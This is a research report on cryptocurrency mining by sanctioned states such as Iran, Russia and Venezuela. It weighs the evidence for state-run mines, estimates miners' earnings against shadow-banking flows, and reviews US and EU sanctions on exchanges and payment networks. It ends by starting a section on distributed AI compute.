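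Russian miners can supply only a small fraction of the cryptocurrency importers need. An industry association told the press that Russians mined 54,000 bitcoins in 2023, worth $3.5 billion. That valuation used the price of spring 2024. Bitcoin never reached $45,000 in 2023, so the coins were worth well under $2.5 billion when miners earned them. The block subsidy has since halved. With 17% of world hashrate, Russian miners now earn about 28,000 coins a year, worth $1.1 billion at the price of 5 December 2026. Wiśniewska's figures imply that Russia's foreign trade comes to about $800 billion a year, so a year's mined coins would cover about one part in 700 of it. Importers who want to pay in cryptocurrency on any scale have to buy most of it from sellers other than Russian miners, and many already prefer stablecoins.

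## Mining by the state itself in sanctioned countries

Russia lets miners keep their coins, while Iran tries to buy them. A state that runs its own machines doesn't need to register miners or force them to sell, because the coins go to an address it already controls. But it also takes on costs and risks that private miners would otherwise bear.

If a state owned the farm of 100 Antminer S21 XPs from the earlier examples, it would receive all $32,594 of coins the farm produced in a month at the hashprice of 1 October 2026. But it would first have to spend about $300,000 in foreign currency on the machines. Earning that back would take about nine months at October's hashprice, or 19 months at the hashprice of 6 December. The state would also supply the farm's electricity. The farm's manager may never see a power bill, and so might keep mining at a loss that would make a private miner switch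 off.

Theft by insiders is another risk. Anyone who holds the private key can send the coins away, and no bank can reverse the payment. An operator can also steal coins before they arrive, by pointing ten of the 100 rigs at a personal pool account. The farm's output would fall by 10%, which could be mistaken for the effect of broken machines or a rise in difficulty. A treasury can require several officials to sign each payment and compare the pool's records with the number of rigs running. These checks are hard to carry out if an army owns the farm and keeps inspectors out.

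The table ranks the cases by how good the evidence is that a state body mines.

| Case | Who owns the machines | Who supplies the power | Where the coins go | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | An army brigade and, reportedly, other state bodies | State power system | Unknown | The army's own announcement; an industry analyst |
| Russian military intelligence | Unclear | Unknown | Servers and web addresses for hacking | A US indictment that describes a payment |
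| Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Unclear | Reportedly subsidized or free public power | Unknown | Reports of armed protection; a law on power connections |
| Transnistria | Private firms with Russian ties | A power station burning unpaid-for Russian gas | Allegedly, influence operations in Moldova | A payment for equipment; sanctions notices |
| Occupied Donbas | Unknown | Coal-fired power stations | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
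| Abkhazia | Unknown | A hydroelectric dam and Russian imports | Unknown | Power prices and public reports |
| North Korea | Commercial firms that rent out mining power | The same firms | Back to the hackers, as clean coins | Research on one hacking group |
| Belarus | No known state mine | – | – | Official encouragement only |

### Venezuela's army

Venezuela legalized mining in September 2020, while under heavy American sanctions. Its cryptocurrency regulator, Sunacrip, told miners to join a single national pool. The operator of a compulsory pool can see every miner's output, deduct tax and withhold payments, whereas Iran has to estimate its miners' output from electricity meters. But a miner can switch a rig to a foreign pool in minutes, so the rule works only if the state inspects farms or blocks other pools.

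Two months later, an army engineering brigade announced its own mining center at Fuerte Tiuna, a large military base in Caracas. The brigade presented the rigs as a source of income that sanctions could not block. The announcement is unusually good evidence of who owned the machines, but it does not establish how many coins they earned or who received them.

In March 2023 the authorities arrested Joselit Ramírez, the head of Sunacrip, the agency that licensed miners, in a corruption investigation. The case concerned oil money rather than mined coins. Proceeds from oil sales, some of them paid for in cryptocurrency, had not reached the state oil company. The oil minister, Tareck El Aissami, resigned. Many licensed farms had to close while the government reorganized Sunacrip, and in May 2024 the electricity ministry ordered mining farms off the grid.

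Venezuela's government reaffirmed its mining ban on 7 May 2026, when electricity demand was at a nine-year high. Yet Philpot estimates that the country's hashrate rose that spring from about 5 to 6 EH/s. An analyst who writes as El Sultán told Philpot that the state runs the overwhelming majority of this mining, using power that the grid cannot deliver to customers, while police raid private miners who draw on residential supply.

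That account relies heavily on one person, Alessandro Cecere, who writes as El Sultán. He also wrote Hashrate Index's country report, *Bitcoin Mining Around the World*, and co-wrote its regional survey, *The State of Bitcoin Mining in Latin America (2026)*. The survey lists the Caroní river basin among Latin America's richest sources of renewable power, which makes surplus electricity plausible but doesn't show who owns the rigs. A rise of 1 EH/s is also small enough to be an error in the estimate, and Philpot can't tell whether new machines arrived or old ones ran for longer.

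At December's hashprice, 6 EH/s earns about $42 million a year, a small sum for an oil exporter. The United States has licensed some business with Venezuela since the removal of President Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. If state mining grew while sanctions were easing, surplus energy explains the growth better than sanctions do.

### A payment by Russian military intelligence

The clearest account of how a state body used mined coins comes from a 2018 US indictment of officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over hacking during the 2016 US election. RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a commentary by Neil Barnett, quotes the indictment's claim that the group funded its computer infrastructure partly by mining bitcoin. The group used coins from that mining to pay a Romanian company to register dcleaks.com, a website used to publish stolen emails.

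This is strong evidence because the payment passed through a processing company in the United States, whose records investigators could compare with the public ledger and the website's registration. But an indictment is only an accusation, and no court has tried the officers. The passage also omits where the machines were and who paid for their electricity. The sums were probably small, since registering a web address is cheap. The GRU seems to have wanted coins with no history for covert purchases, a motive unrelated to surplus energy or a shortage of foreign currency.

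### Iran's Revolutionary Guards

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force separate from the regular army, also controls a large business empire. Many accounts of Iranian mining treat the Corps as a major miner, but much of the evidence is indirect.

The best-known site is a farm in Rafsanjan, which Elliptic said was reportedly a joint project with a "military organization". CoinDesk identifies the operator as the Iran and China Investment Development Group and the Chinese investor as a company called RHY. The authorities had certified the farm but shut it down in January 2021 after a widespread power cut. IranWire reports that in April the local member of parliament said it would reopen because the Chinese money in it "should not be lost".

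The farm reportedly used 175 of the 600 megawatts allotted to all mining in Iran. Tavanir's two counts for 2021 put licensed mining at 209 and 310 megawatts, so at full power this farm alone would have used between 56% and 84% of the licensed total. Power figures can't show who ultimately owned the farm, though, and the named investors don't establish that the Guards had a stake.

Middle East Forum's *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State*, an opinion piece by the energy analyst Dalga Khatinoglu, alleges that the Guards used weapons to resist the energy ministry's attempt to close an illegal mine in 2021. The energy ministry asked the intelligence ministry for help but got no answer. Parliament then passed a law in 2022 that let military institutions set up private electricity connections. According to Khatinoglu, this gave the Guards access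 to subsidized power and to some of the free power reserved for public bodies, which they could use for mining with little oversight.

Armed resistance would be good evidence that the Guards controlled the mine, or at least protected its owner. But the article does not identify the site, and its figure of more than 10,000 licensed mining facilities in 2022 far exceeds the 118 licensed centers that officials counted in June of that year. The law makes hidden mining easier, but it is not evidence that hidden mining happened.

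Traced payments are better evidence that the Guards use cryptocurrency than that they mine it. Researchers follow the money from wallets that the United States or Israel has linked to the Guards. The Jerusalem Post reports that Chainalysis attributed half of Iran's cryptocurrency volume in 2025 to the Guards, but that estimates of the state-linked share vary significantly. Because the Guards have other sources of coins, these wallets don't show that they mine, though Naharnet cited government action against such wallets in suggesting that the Guards might be involved in mining. The US Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* describes a broker who has processed more than $100 million in cryptocurrency since 2023 for oil sales by the Guards' foreign operations arm. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury's financial intelligence bureau, adds that the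 Guards launder cryptocurrency through shell companies.

An analyst looking for mining would check whether a known Guard wallet receives regular payments from a mining pool. The pool could then match the payments to an account and the internet addresses behind it. A careful miner could hide those addresses with a VPN or have the pool pay an intermediary.

The Guards very probably protect some mines and profit from them, but the evidence does not support any particular figure for what share of Iran's mining they own.

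### Transnistria, Donbas and Abkhazia

RUSI argues that Russian interests also mine in three territories under Russian protection, where private businesspeople do covert work for the state while enriching themselves.

The evidence is best for Transnistria, a breakaway strip of Moldova with about 300,000 people and a 2,500-megawatt power station. For years the Russian company Gazprom supplied Transnistria with gas and added the cost to a debt of about $7 billion that nobody expected the territory to repay. Transnistria passed a law on mining in 2018 and advertised a state-backed technology park with power at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

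Goweb International, an offshore company managed by Russian businessmen, spent $8.7 million on mining equipment for Transnistria in January 2018, according to the Moldovan group Anticoruptie. It paid through a Latvian bank that the US Treasury accused of money laundering the next month. Goweb claimed 40 megawatts of capacity. Based on RUSI's figure for the electricity needed to mine one bitcoin in 2024, a farm that size would have produced about 410 bitcoins a year, worth about $40 million at the time.

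RUSI thinks it "highly likely" that coins mined in Transnistria have paid for efforts to destabilize Moldova. Igor Chaika, a Russian businessman, promoted mining there and reportedly planned to invest 400 million roubles in it. In 2024 Switzerland sanctioned him for funnelling money to the Moldovan projects of the FSB, Russia's security service. These facts make the link possible, but Chaika could have used other money, and RUSI doesn't trace any coins from a Transnistrian mine to a Moldovan recipient.

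The technology park's website has gone offline, and little news of the park has appeared since 2019. RUSI suggests that the operators now prefer discretion, but the project may just as easily have failed. Mining in Transnistria also became much harder in January 2025, when Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine and the region had severe power cuts.

The evidence for occupied Donbas is weaker. Unnamed sources told RUSI that the FSB protects at least two mining centers, one of them at a Donetsk metals plant. Coal-fired stations that once supplied heavy industry could power them. RUSI also suggests that miners may use electricity stolen from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, but the plant's reactors have generated no power for the grid since September 2022.

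Electricity in Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia, has cost as little as half a cent per kilowatt-hour. Cheap power attracts private miners too, so it is poor evidence of a state operation. RUSI cites reports that mining fell steeply after 2023 in both Abkhazia and the rest of Georgia, but Philpot estimates that Georgian hashrate grew 22% in the year to mid-2026, to 11 EH/s.

### North Korea and Belarus

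North Korea makes far more from theft than from any mining that outsiders have found. Croft reports that US prosecutors charged three North Korean programmers in 2021 with conspiring to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion in money and cryptocurrency. In 2019, a United Nations panel estimated that the country's hackers had raised up to $2 billion. At the bitcoin price of 5 December 2026, a miner with 1% of world hashrate would need about 30 years to earn $2 billion.

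Theft is also easier to document than mining, because a victim can report the loss and give investigators an address to follow. A small mine inside North Korea would leave no victim and no such address, so some may well exist undetected. The hacking group mentioned earlier laundered stolen coins by renting mining power, so it needed no machines or electricity of its own.

Belarus has openly encouraged mining. President Alexander Lukashenko legalized it by decree in 2017 and later suggested powering it with surplus electricity from the country's nuclear plant. This support doesn't show that the state itself mines. Security experts told Croft in 2021 that they had seen no sign of the Belarusian state using cryptocurrency to evade sanctions, though the West has added many sanctions since then.

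### Can hashrate data reveal a secret mine?

In 2025 Frank Holmes, co-founder of the mining company HIVE Digital, said that sanctioned states were secretly mining Bitcoin and that their mining was visible in the hashrate. According to CryptoSlate's *Sanctioned nations are secretly mining Bitcoin*, Holmes linked a recent fall in mining difficulty to military strikes on Iranian power infrastructure and suggested that Iran's military had been mining.

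Iran's mining was too small for this to work. Philpot estimates it at about 7 EH/s in mid-2025, less than 1% of the Bitcoin network and half of what HIVE was running. Mining difficulty fell by about 7.5% that June, but mining analysts mostly attributed the drop to summer shutdowns by American miners.

Random variation in block arrivals would alone also hide a change as small as Iran's. Nobody measures the network's total hashrate directly, so analysts estimate it from how quickly blocks arrive. The typical random variation in a count of blocks is about the square root of the count. That is 12 blocks, or 8%, for the 144 blocks expected in a day, and 45 blocks, or about 2%, for the 2,016 blocks between difficulty adjustments. A loss of 0.8% of the network would stay within the typical random variation for about three and a half months, and by then many other miners would have joined or left.

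The much heavier strikes of 2026 had a similarly small effect on the network's total hashrate. Philpot estimates that Iran lost about 7 EH/s between the first and second quarters, while the network lost 62 EH/s. Iran therefore accounted for about 11% of the decline, and low mining revenue explains most of the rest. The network lost another 64 EH/s in the following quarter, when Iran's hashrate barely changed.

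A sudden drop in world hashrate can reveal how much mining a country does if its share is large enough and the cause is clear. On 5 January 2022, Kazakhstan shut down its internet during violent protests, at once cutting off miners who supplied more than a tenth of world hashrate. Fortune (2022) describes the resulting drop as the first rough indication of how much mining took place there, but the drop could not be used to separate state mines from private ones.

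The same problem affects estimates for individual countries. With rigs that need 25 joules per terahash, the 7 EH/s that Iran lost would use 175 megawatts. The Rafsanjan farm reportedly used that much, but so would tens of thousands of rigs in apartments. Changes in a country's share are even harder to interpret. Cambridge Judge Business School warns that a country's share can shrink without any fall in its mining if other countries grow faster. Conversely, Norway entered the top ten in 2026 without adding any hashrate, because Kazakhstan's fell.

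### Bhutan and the energy motive

Bhutan, which is not under sanctions, mines bitcoin through a state investment company. The mines run on hydropower from Himalayan rivers, which produce a surplus in summer. *11 Governments Sponsor Bitcoin Mining* (2025), by the blockchain analytics company Arkham, dates the start of mining to 2020. Arkham has also identified Bhutan's wallets, so anyone can track the coins moving in and out. Outsiders therefore know far more about Bhutan's mining than about any case in the table.

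Surplus power alone can lead a state to mine, so state mining in a sanctioned country doesn't prove that sanctions are the reason. Arkham's article cites a count by the investment firm VanEck of 11 countries that put government resources into mining. It names nine of them, and of those only Iran is under broad sanctions. The list leaves out Venezuela and would also miss states that hide their mining, but energy still looks like the more common motive.

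Japan is on the list because a state-backed utility is working with Canaan, a maker of mining machines. *The Nation-State Hash Race*, on the investor site Securities.io, says the utility will adjust the machines' power use to steady the grid. VanEck expects more governments to mine as American companies move into AI (*Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck*, 2026), though it holds bitcoin and has an interest in saying so.

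When and where a state mines is a clue to its motive. Bhutan mines with surplus summer power. A state that keeps mining during blackouts must value the coins more than supplying power to factories and homes, perhaps because it badly needs foreign currency. But the people who control the machines may also be profiting while others go without power.

### Who gains when an armed body runs the machines

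A mine controlled by the Guards could be profitable for them and still lose money for Iran. At the hashprice of 6 December 2026, a 100-megawatt farm of S21 XPs with free electricity would earn about $52 million a year. A licensed miner would pay about $88 million for the same electricity at the export tariff. The Guards would keep the $52 million, less the cost of machines and upkeep, while the power company would lose the revenue and other customers would have less electricity. Sanctions make it hard for Iran to use export earnings, so the true loss may be smaller than $88 million. But the country loses whenever the power is worth more than about $59 per MWh, and the Guards have no financial reason to stop mining when it is.

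Individuals can also take coins from the organization they work for or from people in its power. Iran International's *IRGC agents stole millions during crypto fraud case, leaked files reveal* (2025) found that senior officers in the Guards' intelligence organization stole about $21 million in cryptocurrency while investigating an exchange called Cryptoland. Leaked files can identify the people involved, which meter readings and hashrate charts can't. They are also rare, and whoever leaks them chooses what to release. The US Treasury describes similar behavior among hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry, some of whom put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations and attacked Iranian companies.

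The coins in those cases came from theft, not mining, but an officer with the keys to a mine's wallet would have the same opportunity. State mining avoids leakage to private miners, but the treasury may still receive little if the body running the machines keeps the coins. Such a mine is also harder for a government to shut down during a power shortage. Khatinoglu reports that media close to the Guards have publicized the Guards' raids on unauthorized miners, although policing illegal mining isn't the Guards' job. He sees the raids as a way to shift blame for the blackouts. They would also leave more subsidized power for any mines that the Guards protect.

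## What the coins bought and how sanctions authorities responded

Outsiders have connected mined coins to very few purchases. According to a US indictment, Russian military hackers used bitcoin they had mined to register a website. Iran announced a $10 million import order in 2022, but did not disclose where the coins came from or whether the supplier had been paid. Because so few payments are known, the best way to gauge what mining bought is to estimate how much it could have bought.

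### What a country's miners can earn

At 3.125 new bitcoins per block and 144 blocks a day, miners worldwide receive 164,250 coins a year before fees. A country's miners receive a share of these coins roughly equal to their share of world hashrate. The table uses Philpot's estimates for Iran before and after the strikes of February 2026, and a share of 17% for Russia. It shows the coins' value at two prices. The first is an illustrative $80,000, a little below the October 2026 average of about $87,000 implied by miners' worldwide revenue. The second is the $40,907 that bitcoin reached on 5 December.

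| Country and share | Coins a year | Value at $80,000 | Value at $40,907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 0.9% | 1,478 | $118 million | $60 million |
| Iran, 0.2% | 329 | $26 million | $13 million |
| Russia, 17% | 27,923 | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

These sums are the gross revenue of every miner in the country, licensed or hidden, before the cost of power and machines, not the state's income. In Iran, licensed farms probably use 9 to 13% of the power that goes into mining. If their rigs are about as efficient as other miners' rigs, only $11 million to $15 million of the $118 million could pass through the compulsory sale each year. The central bank would have to pay rials for those coins, so it would gain about $2 million to $3 million at the 20% exchange-rate gap assumed earlier. Russia's tax service expected only about $7 million from miners for 2025, when they earned roughly $2.7 billion.

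Iranian mining earned more in 2021. Elliptic estimated that it gave the country access to hundreds of millions of dollars a year for imports. This fits the IMF's figures, by which a 3% share came to about $500 million a year. Elliptic also estimated that the mining used 10 million barrels of crude a year, so each barrel earned roughly $50 before other costs, compared with about $19 for a barrel burned to run older rigs at the hashprice of 6 December 2026. The block subsidy has halved since 2021 and is now split across more than five times as much hashrate.

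Iran's central bank has bought far more cryptocurrency than the country's licensed miners could have supplied. It has bought more than $500 million of the dollar stablecoin USDT. At a bitcoin price of $80,000, all Iranian miners together would take about four years to earn that much if they had a 0.9% share of global Bitcoin mining, or 19 years if they had a 0.2% share.

### Shadow banking and the A7 network

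Ordinary bank accounts also carry far more Iranian money than mining earns. In November 2026 FinCEN identified about $14.7 billion of transactions between January 2025 and August 2026 that might be linked to Iranian shadow banking. Shadow banking here means networks of exchange houses and front companies that make and receive payments for sanctioned Iranians. Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) lists the busiest routes, all ending at banks in the United Arab Emirates. About $2.6 billion came from banks in mainland China, $981 million from Singapore and $922 million from the United Kingdom.

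The companies behind these transfers worked in industries such as oil, shipping and technology procurement. FinCEN did not mention miners. Over the same 20 months, Iranian miners with 0.9% of world hashrate would have earned about $197 million at $80,000 a coin, equal to 1.3% of the total.

The $14.7 billion is a rough measure. It comes from transactions that US financial institutions reported as suspicious, which doesn't prove that Iran was behind them. It may count money that passed through several front companies more than once, and it misses payments that no US institution saw. Still, it works out at $8.8 billion a year, close to the $9 billion that FinCEN identified for 2024. The sanctions imposed up to August 2026 had not visibly reduced the flow, though banks may have become better at spotting it.

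Russia has a larger channel, the payment network A7. Ilan Shor, a pro-Russian Moldovan lobbyist convicted of fraud, founded it with Promsvyazbank, a state-owned bank that serves the Russian defence industry. A7 launched A7A5, a stablecoin pegged to the rouble and issued by a company in Kyrgyzstan. Holders can exchange A7A5 for other cryptocurrencies, or for local currencies outside Russia, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026), an analysis by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM.

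A7 claimed in January 2026 to have handled 7.5 trillion roubles, or $91.5 billion, equal to about 13% of Russia's foreign trade transactions in 2025. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026) reports that FinCEN identified just over $17 billion that passed through A7's "sub-agents", its foreign front companies, between January 2025 and June 2026. The true figure may well lie in between, because A7 attracts customers by looking big and FinCEN can count only the companies it has found. Even $17 billion is about five times what Russian miners would have earned in those 18 months at $80,000 a coin.

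But A7's payment volume differs from income because A7 moves money that Russian companies have already earned elsewhere, and the same dollar can pass through it several times. Mining brings in new money, so a dollar of mining revenue is worth more to a sanctioned country than a dollar of A7's turnover. PISM quotes an estimate by the analytics company TRM Labs of about $158 billion in sanctions-related cryptocurrency volume in 2025, most of it linked to Russia. This estimate also measures volume rather than income, and PISM notes that it was so high partly because governments had sanctioned A7, which brought A7's transactions into the count.

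### Why importers prefer stablecoins

According to FinCEN (2026), Iranian middlemen are likely to choose stablecoins because the coins are easy to sell, easy to settle in, and steady in price. A steady price matters a great deal to a supplier who invoices in dollars. A supplier who accepted $1 million in bitcoin at October's average price and kept it until 5 December would have had about $470,000 left. With USDT, the supplier could have held the $1 million and used it to pay for raw materials.

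An importer with mined bitcoin will therefore often have to swap it for stablecoins before a supplier will accept payment. That swap gives up bitcoin's main advantage under sanctions, which is that nobody can freeze it. A stablecoin's issuer controls the program that records balances and can block an address, after which the owner's private key no longer moves the tokens held there.

If the US figures are right, freezes have already cost Iran more than mining could quickly replace. In June 2026 the US Treasury claimed in *Economic Fury Targets Iran’s Largest Digital Asset Exchange for Terror Finance* that its actions had led to the freezing of nearly half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency linked to the Iranian regime. That is about four years of revenue for the country's miners on the more generous estimate in the table. At about the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We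 have seized about a billion dollars of their crypto", according to Iran Herald's *Washington targets Iranian digital asset firms in crackdown*. Freezing differs from seizing because frozen tokens still belong to their owner, but that doesn't explain why the amount seized would be twice the amount frozen, so the lower figure is safer to use.

A sanctioned buyer also runs a risk when it gets stablecoins straight from the issuer, which creates, or "mints", new tokens for customers who pay in ordinary money. FinCEN found that supposed trust companies in Hong Kong and Eastern Europe had bought stablecoins this way for the Revolutionary Guards. Such a company becomes the issuer's direct customer and has to explain its business, so FinCEN told financial institutions to watch for new foreign customers that quickly need higher minting limits.

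Sanctioned states can avoid an unfriendly issuer by using a new stablecoin. A7A5 does this for Russia, and FinCEN names the USDZ token, associated with the sanctioned company Zedxion, as an Iranian attempt. Tether, the issuer of USDT, can't freeze either of them. But a factory in China has little use for a rouble token like A7A5, so somebody usually has to convert it into money the factory wants, and sanctions authorities can target the exchange that does so. They can also ban the token itself, as the EU did with A7A5 in October 2025.

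### From BitRiver to BitBank

American sanctions on the mining industry began in April 2022, when the Treasury sanctioned BitRiver and ten of its Russian subsidiaries. The sanctions relied on miners' need for imported equipment and ordinary money. Yet Russia's share of world mining now appears to be about 17%, compared with the IMF's estimate of close to 11% for 2021. The two figures come from different methods, and Russian mining might have grown even faster without the sanctions, but they did not stop Russia from becoming the second-largest mining country.

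The Taipei Times noted that if BitRiver's customers lost computing power, mining difficulty would drop and miners who didn't use BitRiver could earn more. Some of those miners could be in Russia. Sanctions can't shut down rigs already running on Siberian power, though they can make new ones harder to buy.

In 2026 the United States concentrated on the exchanges where Iranians buy and sell coins. In January it sanctioned two related exchanges, Zedxion and Zedcex, which are registered in the United Kingdom and linked to the Iranian financier Babak Zanjani. On 1 May the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2026), explained that all Iranian cryptocurrency exchanges count as Iranian financial institutions. American companies therefore have to block the property of any such exchange, even if it is not on a sanctions list.

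A month later the Treasury named four exchanges anyway. It claimed that Nobitex, the largest, took in more than half of the cryptocurrency flowing into Iranian exchanges and services in 2025, and had helped the central bank get hundreds of millions of dollars in stablecoins to support the rial. Wallex took in another 12% and Bitpin 10%, so three companies handled nearly three-quarters of the inflow. Ramzinex, the fourth, had processed over $2.45 billion since 2018.

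Listing the exchanges by name put more pressure on foreigners. OFAC's *Are non-U.S. persons exposed to sanctions for dealing with digital asset exchanges* (2026) warns that a foreign company that supports one of them can be sanctioned too, and that a foreign bank can lose its U.S. accounts. A bank in Dubai would lose far more money without access to dollars than it could earn from an Iranian exchange.

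In August the US Treasury announced sanctions on Shelbit, an exchange with companies in Georgia and the Emirates, and accused the exchanges Iran relies on of laundering billions (*Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran’s IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance*). The payments it described between Shelbit and the Revolutionary Guards were far smaller, at just over $1 million in one direction and just over $2 million in the other. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs puts Shelbit's total volume above $6.3 billion, so the payments traced to the Guards make up about 0.05% of it. Investigators probably don't know all of the Guards' addresses, and they may not have published everything they know. But much of Shelbit's business came from customers such as a Persian-language gambling network, so its total volume is a poor measure of how much it moved for the Iranian state.

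The US Treasury made larger claims against BitBank, which it sanctioned on 17 September. *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Digital Asset Exchange Enabling the Iranian Regime* describes BitBank as a "priority digital assets venture" that Zanjani controls. *US targets Iran's crypto lifeline* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that officials alleged BitBank had sent hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency to the Guards and processed payments from ships seeking safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. If so, Iran has a source of coins that needs no mining rigs or electricity. It could also bring in more than mining, because with a 0.2% share of global Bitcoin mining, all of Iran's miners together would need almost four years to earn $100 million.

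### Sanctions on whole industries

Until August 2026, the Treasury needed a specific reason to sanction an Iranian cryptocurrency business, such as support for the Guards or a role in the country's financial sector. A determination by OFAC (2026) on 24 August added digital assets to the parts of Iran's economy in which operating is enough to be sanctioned. The underlying order had covered mining since 2020, but only the mining of minerals.

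The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's guide *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026) notes that OFAC has not yet defined "operating" in the new sectors. In other programs the term has broadly included production, sales, financing and procurement. On that reading, a licensed bitcoin miner in Iran could be sanctioned even if its only connection to the government was its licence. A foreign company that sold rigs to a sanctioned miner, or a pool that paid it, could also be sanctioned for providing support, even if no American person or dollar was involved.

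This power makes it easier to sanction miners whom officials have already identified, but it doesn't help officials find others. It will therefore probably most affect foreign companies that can choose whether to do business with Iran.

The EU has taken a similar approach toward Russia. In April 2026, its 20th sanctions package banned transactions with Russian and Belarusian cryptocurrency service providers and support for developing Russia's cryptocurrency infrastructure. Sanctioning exchanges one at a time had worked badly. The United States and Britain sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in 2022, and in March 2025 the US and several European countries seized its servers and froze more than $26 million. Grinex, a new exchange in Kyrgyzstan, then took over its operations.

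A general ban on Russian and Belarusian providers means European companies have to avoid a new Russian exchange from the day it opens. But Grinex is in Kyrgyzstan, so the ban does not obviously cover it. The EU still has to list companies in other countries by name, and in July it added more than a dozen cryptocurrency firms. The best known is HTX, an exchange based in the Seychelles, according to IntelliNews' *Russia builds crypto infrastructure, adopts regulation* (2026).

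The United States has since moved to restrict A7's access to banks. On 1 October the Treasury declared A7 a "significant transnational criminal organization", Meduza (2026) reported, and FinCEN proposed a rule that would bar American financial institutions from transfers involving its sub-agents. The proposal relies on A7's need for bank accounts, much as the BitRiver sanctions relied on miners' need for ordinary money. This approach should work better against A7, because a payment network can't operate without bank accounts, whereas a miner can still earn coins without them.

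### Has the pressure worked?

On 2 December 2026 the Treasury marked 100 days of Operation Economic Outcast, its campaign against Iran's economy. It claimed to have severely disrupted the oil trade, weakened the rial and helped immobilize hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. It said the rial fell to a record low of about 3 million to the dollar in late November and had lost more than 60% of its value in less than a year. But Iran was also at war, and the US Navy had been blockading its ports since April. Cryptocurrency sanctions may have contributed to the rial's fall, but nobody could separate their effect from the blockade's.

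Iran's Foreign Ministry condemned the campaign and accused Washington of endangering the health and livelihoods of ordinary Iranians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran crypto evasion networks test US sanctions after 100-day Treasury drive*. The complaint has some merit in the case of exchanges, because sanctions on an exchange affect all of its customers. More than 10 million people had used Iranian exchanges by 2025, many of them presumably to protect savings from the falling rial. But this doesn't refute the Treasury's claim that the central bank also used Nobitex.

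Outside experts doubt that naming more targets will be enough. Ella Rosenberg, a specialist in terrorist financing at a Jerusalem research center, told reporters that sanctions on addresses are very hard to enforce once people have used them and moved the money. PISM judges the results against Russia to be moderate, with sanctions increasingly effective against centralized businesses but of limited effect on services that no company runs. Redbord of TRM thinks state-linked Iranians now run cryptocurrency infrastructure built for evading sanctions, but TRM sells tracing services and gains when governments see a large problem.

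The authorities keep sanctioning new intermediaries. In early November the United States sanctioned eight Canadian money-transfer companies that it accused of handling business for sanctioned Iranians. On 23 November it sanctioned dozens more people and companies (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). The long list of targets could mean that enforcement is catching up, or that Iran replaces each one quickly. The rate of shadow banking has barely changed since 2024, which suggests replacement, but FinCEN's figures stop in August 2026, just as the broadest measures began.

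### Why a register also helps foreign governments

If 1,000 licensed miners each find their own buyers, an analyst who identifies one miner's address learns about one small business. If all 1,000 have to sell to the central bank, their coins converge on wallets that the bank controls. The bank can then allocate the coins to importers, but a single leaked contract or a cooperative exchange abroad could reveal one of the wallets. Because bitcoin's ledger is public, the analyst could trace that wallet's payments back to the miners and forward to the suppliers. Exchanges could then start refusing coins from all of those addresses.

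A register of miners carries a similar risk. If Russia's register leaked, the addresses that miners have declared would save foreign officials years of detective work. Unlicensed miners are much harder to sanction, for the same reason that they are hard to tax. Unlicensed mining therefore protects some coins from foreign governments, but the home government can't direct those coins to the imports it wants.

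Even hidden miners become easier to reach when they sell their coins. Nobitex gave the Iranian central bank one large market in which to get stablecoins, but that also made the exchange a large target for the United States and for thieves. Hackers took $90 million from it in June 2025, about nine months of combined revenue for all Iranian miners, assuming a 0.9% share of global mining and a price of $80,000 a coin.

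The longer a state keeps its coins in one place, the more it can lose. If Iran's central bank bought all the coins in that estimate and passed them on within a week, about $2.3 million would be at risk at any moment. If it saved them for a year, $118 million would be at risk. Redbord noted that Shelbit's wallets held almost no balances, which would leave little to freeze. A central bank that keeps stablecoins in reserve to support its currency can't avoid the risk this way.

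Russia will face more of this risk as Law 282-FZ moves domestic trade to licensed intermediaries. Sber, the country's largest bank, planned to have a digital depository ready by 1 December 2026. The depository would record most transactions in its own books instead of on a public ledger, which would hide individual customers from foreign analysts. But Sber would hold customers' coins together in wallets it manages. USDT is one of only three cryptocurrencies that currently qualify for sale to ordinary Russian investors. If Tether identified a Sber wallet holding USDT, it could freeze all the customers' USDT there at once.

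## What distributed AI compute offers a government to take

A government that takes a share of bitcoin mining gets coins, which it can try to spend abroad. AI computers produce trained models and the answers those models give, neither of which works as money. A government could instead copy a model, use one as a customer, or claim time on the machines.

### Training, inference and weights

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. To set the weights during training, chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change each weight so that the model predicts the text slightly better, make the changes, and start on the next batch. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, without changing the weights.

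Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 72 billion weights that trains on 1.1 trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training is hard to spread out because all the chips work on the same weights. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes chips exchanging updates several times a second. Inference is much easier to divide, since two servers can each run a copy of the same model without communicating.

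### Distributed and decentralized training

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates work across data centers in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Organizations do this mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. The largest training runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and could need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

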